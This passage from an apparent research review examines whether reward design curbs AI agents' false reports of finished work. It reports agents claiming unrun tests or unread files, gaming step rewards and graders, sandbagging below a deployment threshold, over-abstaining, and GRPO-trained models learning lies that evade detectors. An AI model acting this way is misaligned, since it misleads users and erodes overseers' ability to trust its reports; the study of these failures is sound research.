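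| An unpaid target may also increase false claims | Add a numerical target to the instructions without changing the reward | Unclear. This tests existing habits, not the effect of a training reward |
| People lie more about near misses | Compare false claims after small and large failures | No, unless the grader treats the failures differently |
| An early warning of accountability improves judgment, but a late one doesn't | Announce a check of the report before or after the agent does the work | Unclear. This tests instructions, since GRPO needs no warning |
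| Reporting item by item may increase cheating | Ask for one overall claim or a claim about each item, with the same checks | No. Lie aversion gives no prediction about reward |
| Stress about results may impair thinking | None for training | No |

The reward given in training leads to a different prediction from the near-miss effect in people. If a grader accepts every claim of a complete review, an agent that skipped 120 of 240 files gets the same reward for a false claim as one that skipped a single file. Training then gives agents no reason to limit false claims to small failures. In OverclaimBench, the rate of false claims depended little on how much agents had read, which fits this prediction better than the human pattern.

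But suppose the grader picks ten of the 240 files at random and gives no reward if the agent claimed to have read a file it never opened. An agent that skipped one file has a 4.2% chance of being caught, while one that skipped 120 would escape detection less than once in a thousand attempts. False claims would therefore usually earn the full reward when the gap is small and almost never earn anything when it is large. If the agent could tell small gaps from large ones, training could produce a near-miss effect that looks human without any shame or self-justification.

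The prediction about early warnings helps distinguish better work from better reporting. If an agent learns before it starts that someone will compare its report with its transcript, it might open more files. If it learns this only after finishing, it can improve only the report, for example by admitting which files it skipped. An agent might benefit more than people did from a late warning, because it can still consult an exact record of its work.

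Expecting to explain themselves sometimes helps people, but it is less clear that asking an agent to reflect on its work would help. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* reports that self-reflection often made agents' behaviour worse, because they improved their excuses for a violation without correcting it. A grader that rewarded the quality of those explanations could reinforce this habit. The comparison with process accountability would hold only if the grader checked the explanation against what the agent did.

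## Whether process supervision reduces overclaiming

A grader that looks only at the end state can't check whether an agent ran a test it claims to have run. Process supervision could help because it gives feedback on the agent's steps, such as running a test. Whether it makes the final report more truthful depends on whether the grader scores the report as one of those steps, and on what evidence it uses.

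### Who scores each step

In early work on mathematics, people labelled the steps. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Steps before that one counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions. Reinforcement learning produces far too many rollouts for people to label, so developers usually either train a second model, called a process reward model, on such labels or ask a general-purpose language model to judge the steps.

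For an agent, a step is usually one turn, in which it calls a tool or writes a message. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each turn using the history of the run and the tool's response, and the researchers averaged three ratings. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) receives only the original question, the type of tool and the agent's input to it, and decides whether the tool was necessary. Programs can also score some steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses fixed rules to penalise an agent for waiting, for running the same command three times in a row, or for printing fixed text without inspecting or changing anything.

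Developers then combine the step scores with the final result. Zhao, Cao and Hu do this by adding two advantages:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The first term comes from the final result and is the same for every turn of rollout $i$. The second compares the rating of turn $t$ with the ratings of the same-numbered turn in the other rollouts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. They used 0.5. A weight of zero would give ordinary outcome reward.

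The grader's instructions determine how it scores a step in which an agent claims a check it never ran. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts work as checked only if the agent obtains outside evidence about the finished product, for instance by running tests or opening the file it made. Writing that the work "looks correct" or declaring the task complete doesn't count. A grader that followed these rules would give no credit for a check that never took place, but it would penalise the claim only if it were also instructed to.

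### An agent that skips the test

Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug, run the project's tests and report the result. The table shows four rollouts and the advantage that each final report would receive under three scoring methods. The example uses a weight of 0.5, compares reports only with other reports, and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| What the agent did and reported | Result alone | Result, plus a check of the report against the transcript | Result, plus a score for how the report sounds |
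|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug, ran the tests, reported that they passed | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.625 |
| Fixed the bug, skipped the tests, reported that they passed | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.625 |
| Didn't fix the bug, ran the tests, reported that they failed | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.875 |
| Didn't fix the bug, skipped the tests, reported that they passed | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.375 |

When only the result counts, an invented test result gets the same reward as a real one. The middle column adds a step score of 1 for a report that matches the transcript and 0 for one that doesn't. After a failed fix, the honest report now scores higher than the false one instead of tying with it. But an invented test result still has a positive advantage when the fix works, because the reward for success outweighs the lost step score. With these numbers, the step score's weight would have to exceed 1 to make that advantage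 negative.

In the last column, the grader reads only the report and gives 1 to a report of passing tests and 0 to a report of failing ones. The honest report of failure now receives the lowest advantage. Scoring steps this way would encourage false reports after a failure more than scoring the result alone would.

The example also shows why a skipped test is hard for a step grader to catch. The agent never produced a test step, so the grader has no step to mark as wrong. The grader can detect the omission only by comparing the report with the rest of the transcript.

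### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

The case for process supervision began with a similar problem in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and had people check the steps of solutions whose final answers were correct. For models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, the lowest rate of faulty reasoning it reports in those solutions is 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for its best process-based method.

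The difference between those two figures overstates the effect of the reward. The 12.4% model started with only a few worked examples in its prompt, while the 3.8% model first learned to imitate human-written solutions. The researchers also trained some models on final answers after the same imitation step. When they chose each final answer by majority vote, the rate of faulty reasoning was 11.4% before this training and 12.1% after it. When a scoring model chose among the solutions, the rate went from 4.4% to 3.7%. Rewarding final answers therefore changed the rate little, much as rewarding solved puzzles had no reliable average effect on failure reports in the smaller Countdown models. All these rates are imprecise because they come from 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators marked it, and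 22.8% if one was enough.

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems in 2023 and collected about 800,000 step labels. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems and clearly outperformed the outcome-supervised model. These results measure only how often the final answer was right, so they support using step labels to find correct solutions but don't show how often the model reached correct answers through faulty steps.

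Outcome reward nevertheless became more common for training reasoning models. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, attributes this to its low cost and reliability, and gives DeepSeek-R1 as the leading example of a model trained without judgment of its intermediate steps.

Step graders have become much better at checking mathematics. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. A grader trained on the human labels from 2023 scores 56.5 out of 100. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports 85.2 for a 4-billion-parameter grader trained on 3,200 solutions, each labelled only as right or wrong overall. This grader writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on the verdict, but it learns to check the steps because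 doing so helps it get the verdict right.

The same method works much less well on agents. On a test that uses transcripts of agents searching the web, calling tools and serving customers, the best of these graders correctly identified the first error only 49.1% of the time on average. The two tests use different measures, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but there is good reason to expect a gap. A wrong answer in mathematics usually follows from a wrong step. An agent may instead fail because it omitted an action, collected too little evidence or explored unproductively, and none of these needs to leave a step that is clearly wrong. Graders are therefore likely to be weak at detecting omissions such as unread files and skipped tests, which lead to many overclaims.

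### Violations behind successful runs

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined customer-service runs that had passed τ-bench's outcome check, looking for the agent equivalent of faulty reasoning. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then judged every run, using the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript.

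To count as a clean success, a run had to pass six checks. The agent had to:

- follow the company's policy
- describe that policy correctly
- carry out the actions it claimed to have taken
- report the data it retrieved accurately
- respect the customer's stated wishes
- answer the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, and Mistral-Large-3 had the highest, on airline tasks. The researchers read all 131 airline cases and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95%.

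These percentages are not rates of overclaiming, since an agent can break a refund rule and still describe its actions accurately. The closest measure of overclaiming is the check that compares claims with tool calls, which accounted for 18.9% of GPT-5's violations in the airline cases, 14.7% of Mistral's and 2.2% of Kimi's. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never made the tool call. The simulation may have caused some of these cases, because the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message as the confirmation, before the agent could act.

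Cao and colleagues examined violations in runs that passed the outcome check, while Advani examined false claims in runs that failed it. As Advani points out, the two groups can't overlap, so none of the runs in Cao and colleagues' group is a false success like the phantom $686 refund. But an outcome reward based on the same check would have given full marks to every run that Cao and colleagues found to be flawed.

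They recalculated the success rates by multiplying the outcome score by all six checks, so that one violation reduces a run's score to zero. They used this score only for evaluation. If a developer used it as a reward, agents would no longer be rewarded for completing a refund while inventing a policy. But a failed refund would still score zero whether the agent admitted the failure or claimed success. To discourage false claims of success, a check on the agent's claims has to affect the score of failed runs too. A training guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), similarly recommends that rewards for structure and safety apply even when a web agent fails, while rewards for efficiency depend on reaching the goal.

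Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, developed a method that distinguishes between failed runs. After each run, the model lists its errors and quotes the step where each occurred, and a program checks the quotations. Training then penalises those steps. In simulated household tasks, this gave a usable training signal for 95% of rollout groups, compared with 41% under ordinary GRPO, which gets no signal from a group in which every run has the same result. The researchers don't train the model on its diagnoses, because the model could learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

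Even this method may not discourage overclaiming, because it penalizes each type of error according to how strongly that error is associated with failure. If an agent often falsely claimed to have run tests, but skipping those tests rarely led to failure, the claims would receive little or no penalty. The researchers also cap the total penalty so that a successful run always scores higher than a failed one, even if the success includes a false report and the failure is reported honestly.

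### Training agents to wait for evidence

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether process reward makes an agent's claims match what it knows. In one task, an object is hidden under one of several cups, and the agent lifts one cup at a time until it decides to answer. Before each action, it writes down which cups could still hold the object. When the evidence was insufficient and the untrained models had listed more than one cup, they answered anyway on between 3% and 68% of turns.

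An outcome reward can encourage guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues instead based the reward on which answers the agent's observations still allowed, which they calculated using the simulator. Suppose an object is hidden under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two without finding it. Lifting another cup scores about 0, while naming a cup scores about −7.4, even if the guess is right. The reward depends only on the agent's action, not on its written list of possible answers. The researchers also tried scoring the list, but found that scoring the action was enough.

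Across three image-reading models, the share of answers given too early fell from 76–87% to 44–46%. The trained models answered against their own lists on at most 2.2% of the relevant turns. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model and test, whereas training with an outcome reward left the models worse on average than before training.

This is encouraging evidence that rewarding steps can stop agents from committing to more than they have established. But the training changed what the agents did, and their written lists did not become consistently more accurate. An agent can close the gap between its claims and its evidence by collecting more evidence or by claiming less. These agents learned to collect more, but an agent that has already finished a partial review can close the gap only by claiming less. The method also requires a simulator that can determine exactly which answers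 the evidence allows, and no such simulator exists for a code review or a research summary.

### Giving the agent one step at a time

Another approach changes how people run an agent without changing its training. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four existing models business procedures to follow, such as classifying dangerous goods and checking a company's identity. In one condition, the model received the entire procedure at the start. In the other, a server sent one instruction at a time and waited for the model to report finishing it before sending the next.

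When models could see the whole procedure, they sometimes gave the right answer without following it. In the task of vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. Across all tasks in the main comparison, models answered correctly while using fewer than half of the expected tools in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. Showing them one step at a time reduced this to 0.2% to 0.3%.

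Part of the improvement follows from the design, because a model can't skip to the end of a procedure it hasn't seen. The measure is also lenient, since using half the expected tools counts as following the procedure. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse when given one step at a time, falling from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. Giving models one step at a time also made the smallest model more accurate but lowered the accuracy of the three larger ones by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

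The server advances when the model reports a step as done, so a false report could apparently unlock the next instruction. Requiring a report for every step also gives the model more chances to make a false one. In the trivia experiment, similarly, people who reported item by item may have cheated more. Schabert and Peters could detect skipped work because they had separate logs of the tool calls, and they used those logs for their comparison rather than the models' own accounts.

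### The comparison nobody has published

No published experiment appears to train some copies of an agent with outcome reward and others with process reward, then compare how often their final reports are false. Several studies compare the two rewards but measure something else. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that process reward produced more accurate data-analysis agents than outcome reward alone. Zhu and colleagues measured task success, and Zhao, Cao and Hu measured the quality of edited trailers. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) suggests that outcome reward may teach models to call tools without using the results, but it leaves an experiment that varies only the reward for future work.

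Process supervision could reduce overclaiming indirectly, by making agents fail less often. Smyth and colleagues found a similar effect when they required agents to use subagents. Fewer runs ended in a misleading report, but a larger share of the reviews that were still incomplete ended in one. Training that improves the work would therefore leave fewer gaps to misreport, but it would not necessarily make agents more willing to admit the gaps that remain.

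Process supervision can reward good steps regardless of what the agent says afterwards. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring process and outcome separately. In its example, a shopping agent finds the right product but meets a login page before it can add the product to the cart. The agent gets full process credit although the task failed, so it is penalized less for a failure it didn't cause. But if the process score covers only navigation, the agent gets the same credit whether it tells the user about the login page or says the product is in the cart.

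### How agents exploit step rewards

An agent rewarded for individual steps can learn to produce more of them without completing the task. Zhao and colleagues saw this in their trailer-editing agents. They trained one version on the outcome alone, one with a constant weight on step ratings, and one with a weight that they reduced to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates.

| | Outcome only | Constant step reward | Step reward phased out |
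|---|---|---|---|
| Overall task score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on the longest type of task | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per run | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Runs that hit a limit before finishing | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With a constant step reward, the agent inspected more frames and wrote longer reasoning, and its step ratings kept rising while its results got worse. It often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. Phasing out the step reward kept much of the careful inspection and gave the best overall score, with most of the advantage on the longest tasks. A study of overclaiming would have to account for unfinished runs. An agent that never delivers a final report can't make a false one, so its overclaim rate across all runs could fall even if it became no more honest.

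Other researchers have found the same weakness. *What Broke & Why* describes web agents that earned rewards for filling in form fields and kept filling them in without submitting the form. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models added unnecessary steps when the average step score counted towards the reward, and reduced their solutions to a single step when another formula divided by the number of steps. An agent rewarded for each accurate statement in its report could similarly fill it with trivial statements and leave out the failure.

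Some of these loopholes are fairly easy to close. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gives a search agent credit for each piece of evidence only the first time the agent finds it, so repeating the search earns nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* uses its rules about empty steps only to penalize, so the agent has no reason to add steps for credit. A developer could also count step rewards only in successful runs, but *What Broke & Why* warns that this leaves an agent without feedback early in training, when all its runs may fail.

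### Checks performed for show

If a grader rewards checking, an agent may run checks that don't affect its work. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes one version of this, which it calls tool-call hacking, in which the agent makes tool calls in the required format and answers correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper's remedy is to label every search result and make the agent cite those labels in both its reasoning and its answer, so that a grader can trace a claim to its evidence.

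Agents can also check their work in good faith and still submit a faulty program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs that agents had finished and submitted but that failed an independent test. In 71 cases (28.5%), the agent had compared its program with a reference calculation that shared the same error or untested assumption. In another 15, it had changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. An agent in the first group could truthfully report that its results matched the reference. A process grader would probably reward both the check and the report, even though the program was faulty.

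*VerifierBench* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that write programs to check other agents' work. It analysed 16 such programs that imposed requirements the task didn't justify. In eight of them, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that already met the unjustified requirement, so the tests passed and the fault remained. More tests of the same kind would have earned more credit under process supervision without exposing the fault.

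### What the grader can see

Even a grader that has the transcript could realistically judge a report by how it sounds, as in the last column of the bug-fixing example. The language-model judges that Advani tested did poorly even when told to go through the conversation turn by turn, or when the prompt kept the tool outputs but left out everything the agent had written. Newer models are better at comparing individual claims with records, as Yang and colleagues found with GPT-6 Astra, so a grader that checks the report claim by claim may do better than one that forms an overall impression step by step.

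A safer design takes some facts directly from the log. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains agents to write weather reports and accepts a report only if the server's records show that the agent opened the data and the forecast and received at least one verified finding. If the agent submits too early, the environment rejects the report and lists the missing evidence. If the agent still has no evidence at the end, it receives a small fixed penalty, however well it writes. This prevents an agent from earning a reward for a report with no evidence behind it. But one verified finding is enough to pass, so the rest of the report could still be false.

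Comparing every claim with the log would catch more, but some false reports agree with the log. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested a monitor that runs while agents work and flags any value they state that no tool returned. The monitor reduced fabrication overall, but it started checking only after a tool reported an error. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error, the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs. Checking every answer would not have solved the problem, because an agent that correctly adds up an incomplete table reports a wrong total that matches its transcript.

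## Rewarding an honest report directly

Developers can also reward an agent for a true final report, without scoring the steps that led to it. But if they add this reward to the one for completing the task, the two may conflict. An agent that passed its tests by taking a shortcut might gain a little for admitting this and lose the whole task reward, so hiding the shortcut would still earn more reward.

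### A confession after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to keep the two rewards apart. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model to report on that answer. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
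3. A separate reward model scores only this report, for completeness and accuracy.
4. Training applies that score to the text of the confession and never to the main answer.

Suppose a coding agent earns full marks for a program that only works on the tests. If it then confesses, it can earn the confession reward and still keep its marks for the program. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they took.

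The model could still try to fool the reward model that judges confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by tricking the grader. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But if the model did cheat, it can show how, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the model gets more reward by confessing than by denying.

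OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak judge for both outputs. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. In one answer, the model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", as the user had requested, although those weren't their real lengths. As the model learned such tricks, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

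### What the confessions missed

Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of failures it admitted depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have confessed to 90% of its failures if it had misbehaved in 44% of responses, but to only 60% if it had misbehaved in 11%.

OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. Confessions should therefore work better for an agent that knows it skipped half the files than for one that wrongly believes a refund went through, because the second agent would probably repeat its error in the confession.

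Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because false confessions were already rare. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions after training more often identified the instruction it had broken and less often expressed only uncertainty.

Results appeared to get worse on one test, which gives the model a reason to underperform because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did this to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. They also warn that a model may answer the questions in a confession request honestly and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

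### What the user still reads

In the word-count example, the model admitted in its confession that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words, but the letter still had the false label. A user who saw only the letter would have been misled. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The rule that a model loses no reward by confessing also leaves the incentives for its main answer unchanged. Training the model to confess honestly might make its main answers more honest too, since the same model writes both, but the method doesn't reward this. If a developer used confessions to find and penalise false reports, the model would lose reward by confessing and have less reason to be candid. A company could instead show the confession to the user, or use it to decide which jobs a person should check. Either could reduce the harm from overclaiming without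 making the original report more accurate.

### Admitting that a task is impossible

OpenAI also rewarded honesty in the answer itself when it trained o3's successor to admit failure on impossible tasks. Honesty is much easier to grade on such tasks, because the developer knows that any claim to have completed one is false.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the rate of confident answers to chart questions with missing images fell from 87% with o3 to 9% with GPT‑5, and that the rate of deception in ordinary conversations fell from 4.8% to 2.1%. The larger drop was on the chart questions, which could not be answered as asked and were more like the tasks used in training. Other differences between the two models could account for part of either improvement.

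The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing this training, did poorly on OverclaimBench, the test in which agents review large folders. In the 219 runs where they left the review incomplete, they falsely claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time and failed to mention the gap another 45.2% of the time, so 93.6% of the reports were misleading. Smyth and colleagues' counts show that the other nine models together made explicit false claims slightly more often (54.6%) but failed to mention the gap less than half as often (20.5%), which made 75.1% of their reports misleading.

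This pattern would fit training that discouraged false claims of success more than it discouraged silence about unfinished work, but the comparison can't establish that. Smyth and colleagues did not test a copy of GPT-5.6 without the training, and such a copy might have misled even more often. They also don't establish that GPT-5.6 received the same training as GPT-5. Other behaviour changed between releases too. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

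The tasks also require different admissions. An agent facing a missing image has to recognise that it can't do the job. In OverclaimBench, the agent has to disclose that it stopped early on a job it could have finished. A model could learn the first kind of admission without learning the second. The 93.6% figure is good evidence that OpenAI's training hadn't solved the problem in long reviews, but it doesn't show that rewarding admissions has no effect.

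### How large the penalty must be

Most real tasks are possible, so the grader has to find false reports without knowing in advance that the agent failed. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for a success, $a$ for an admission of failure, and $-c$ for a false claim that it catches. It catches a false claim with probability $d$, and otherwise rewards the claim as a success.

| What happened | What the agent reports | Average reward |
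|---|---|---|
| The task succeeded | Success | $1$ |
| The task failed | Failure | $a$ |
| The task failed | Success | $(1-d)-dc$ |

After a failure, an admission earns more than a false claim when

$$c>\frac{1-d-a}{d}.$$

The next table gives the penalty at which the two reports earn the same. Anything larger favours the admission.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Admission earns 0 | Admission earns 0.3 |
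|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0.33 | No penalty needed |
| 90% | 0.11 | No penalty needed |

Better detection helps far more than a harsher penalty. Very large penalties also reduce the reward for true successes when the grader wrongly flags them. With a penalty of 9, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of true successes lowers their average reward from 1 to 0.80.

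An agent that isn't sure whether it succeeded might also report failure too readily. Suppose the grader catches half of all false claims, an admission gets a reward of 0.3, and the developer sets the penalty at 4, ten times the break-even level. Claiming success then has the higher expected reward only if the agent is more than 72% sure it succeeded. An agent that is 70% sure would do better to report failure, although its work is probably fine. Letting the agent report its 70% confidence, and scoring that with something like the Brier rule from the forecasting tournament, would avoid forcing it to choose between claiming success and admitting failure.

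### Paying too much for giving up

A reward for the safe option can teach an agent not to try, as in the maze task that Arora and colleagues used. Suppose success earns 1, an honest admission of failure earns $a$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$. An agent that always reports honestly earns $p+(1-p)a$ on average if it tries and $a$ if it gives up at once, a difference of $p(1-a)$. At a 20% chance of success, trying earns 0.14 more than giving up when an admission earns 0.3, but only 0.02 more when it earns 0.9. Even a small penalty for long rollouts could then make giving up earn more.

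The risk is greater when a model must choose between answering and saying "I don't know", because it can't try and admit failure afterwards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" scored an amount $a$ that the researchers varied. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores $2p-1$ on average by answering, so answering scores more than "I don't know" only when $p$ exceeds $(1+a)/2$.

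| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | "I don't know", 2-billion-parameter Granite | "I don't know", 4-billion-parameter Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The results broadly match the expected rewards. Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and neither model ever declined when the reward for declining was −0.5. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when forced to answer, so at a reward of 0 it would have earned slightly more by declining every question than by answering every one. The weaker model started declining at a much lower reward, so a reward that suits one model may be far too high for another. The percentages are approximate because the test set had about 100 questions.

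GRPO can make the problem worse early in training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It reports that these rewards preserve some abstention, while rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminates it. But *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same rewards led a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to decline 83.0% of a set of factual questions and answer only 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before this training.

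They trace this to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. In such a group, an abstention always has a positive advantage. Rewarding abstentions only slightly more than wrong answers doesn't help, because the usual version of GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses abstain and six are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 0.1. These groups are common early in training, so the model can learn to abstain before it has learned to answer.

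The same push would be useful for an agent's final report, provided that the agent had already made a real attempt at the task. Whenever every rollout had failed, it would favour reports that admit failure over reports that falsely claim success. The danger is that an agent could collect the reward by declaring failure at the start.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to reward an abstention only if none of the model's other attempts at the question succeeded. If any did, an abstention gets the same −1 as a wrong answer. In an initial phase, they also reward only correct answers on part of the data. With this method, wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, while correct answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%. A model trained only for correct answers got 56.3% right, so caution still meant fewer correct answers. Applied to agents, the rule would reward admitting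 failure only on tasks the agent currently can't do. It would also penalise an honest admission after an unlucky failure, so a developer would have to use the rule to judge whether the agent should have kept trying, and score the truth of the report separately.

Rewarding admissions of failure can also be ineffective if the model makes too few of them to reinforce. Feng and colleagues found this in models that had stopped reporting failure, and Jha and colleagues found it on open-ended maths problems. Before training, the Granite model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, and rewarding correct answers and abstentions left the rate at zero. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples that included "I don't know", the rate after reinforcement learning was 39%. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

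*Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses examples aimed more directly at self-reporting. In each of its 770 short dialogues, the model is asked whether its previous answer to a factual question was true, and it replies honestly. Half of the previous answers are false, so the model is trained both to admit errors and to stand by correct answers.

### Using a detector as the grader

FaithDetector could supply the evidence for such a reward. Yang and colleagues built it from GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on common kinds of false report. It splits a coding agent's report into claims and checks each against the records of the work. On 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, it caught 87.0% of the claims human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only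 when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while GPT-6 Astra with a one-sentence prompt did not.

FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file. The annotators accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. If such errors occur independently, a report with six faithful claims has about a one in eight chance of at least one false alarm. Penalising the whole report for any flagged claim would therefore give agents a reason to write shorter and vaguer reports.

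Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving a grader three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent said it had updated seven parts of an interface when it had updated only six. A good correction would keep the six true claims and say which part was missed, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide useful work.

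With an 87% chance of detection, the formula gives a break-even penalty of only 0.15, even if admitting failure earns nothing. But Yang and colleagues measured the 87% rate on reports by agents that had not trained against FaithDetector. They warn that training against it may teach agents to evade detection, and they have not tested whether such training makes reports more accurate.

In a related experiment, Cundy and Gleave (2025, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*) used a detector that reads a model's internal activations to label pairs of true and deceptive answers, then trained models on the resulting preferences. They assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a true answer and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability, honesty would earn a higher average reward once that probability exceeded one third.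 But models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 75% of the lies in the training data.

The fixed-probability calculation fails because training can favor lies that are harder to detect. GRPO samples many wordings from the model and reinforces those that earn a high reward, so the model learns lies that are harder to detect than average. Models trained with DPO, which didn't generate their own answers during training, had deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, similar in purpose to reference anchoring, also kept GRPO models more honest.

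Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies and keeping a separate monitor out of training. FaithDetector falls slightly short of that rate, though the threshold may well differ for a detector that checks claims against records. An agent can't change what it did by rewording its report, but it may learn to make false claims that are hard to check.

### What rewarding true reports can guarantee

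Even a grader that makes no mistakes in training can't guarantee that the agent will be honest afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is correct and honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable. An agent that believes a refund went through is honest when it reports success, even if the refund failed. A grader can reward only truthfulness, because it can check the database but not what the agent believes.

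Rewarding truthfulness can still encourage honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information will give the same answers whether it aims to be honest or truthful. The proof doesn't establish that training will produce an agent with either aim.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer correctly labels every training example. The model might learn to identify correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Either would score perfectly in training, and their answers would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if training selects only for good performance, and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, training may produce a model that predicts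 the evaluator. It doesn't estimate how likely this is.

Their result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes that can be learned during training. In that case, any agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will reproduce the evaluator's judgments, including its errors. OpenAI's experiment with a weak judge seems to conflict with this, since confessions became more honest, possibly because a confession can change the judge's verdict by pointing to evidence. In the theorem, the agent instead earns reward by agreeing with the evaluator's own best guess. The model in the experiment also didn't have to be optimal, and honesty may have been easier to learn than a convincing denial.

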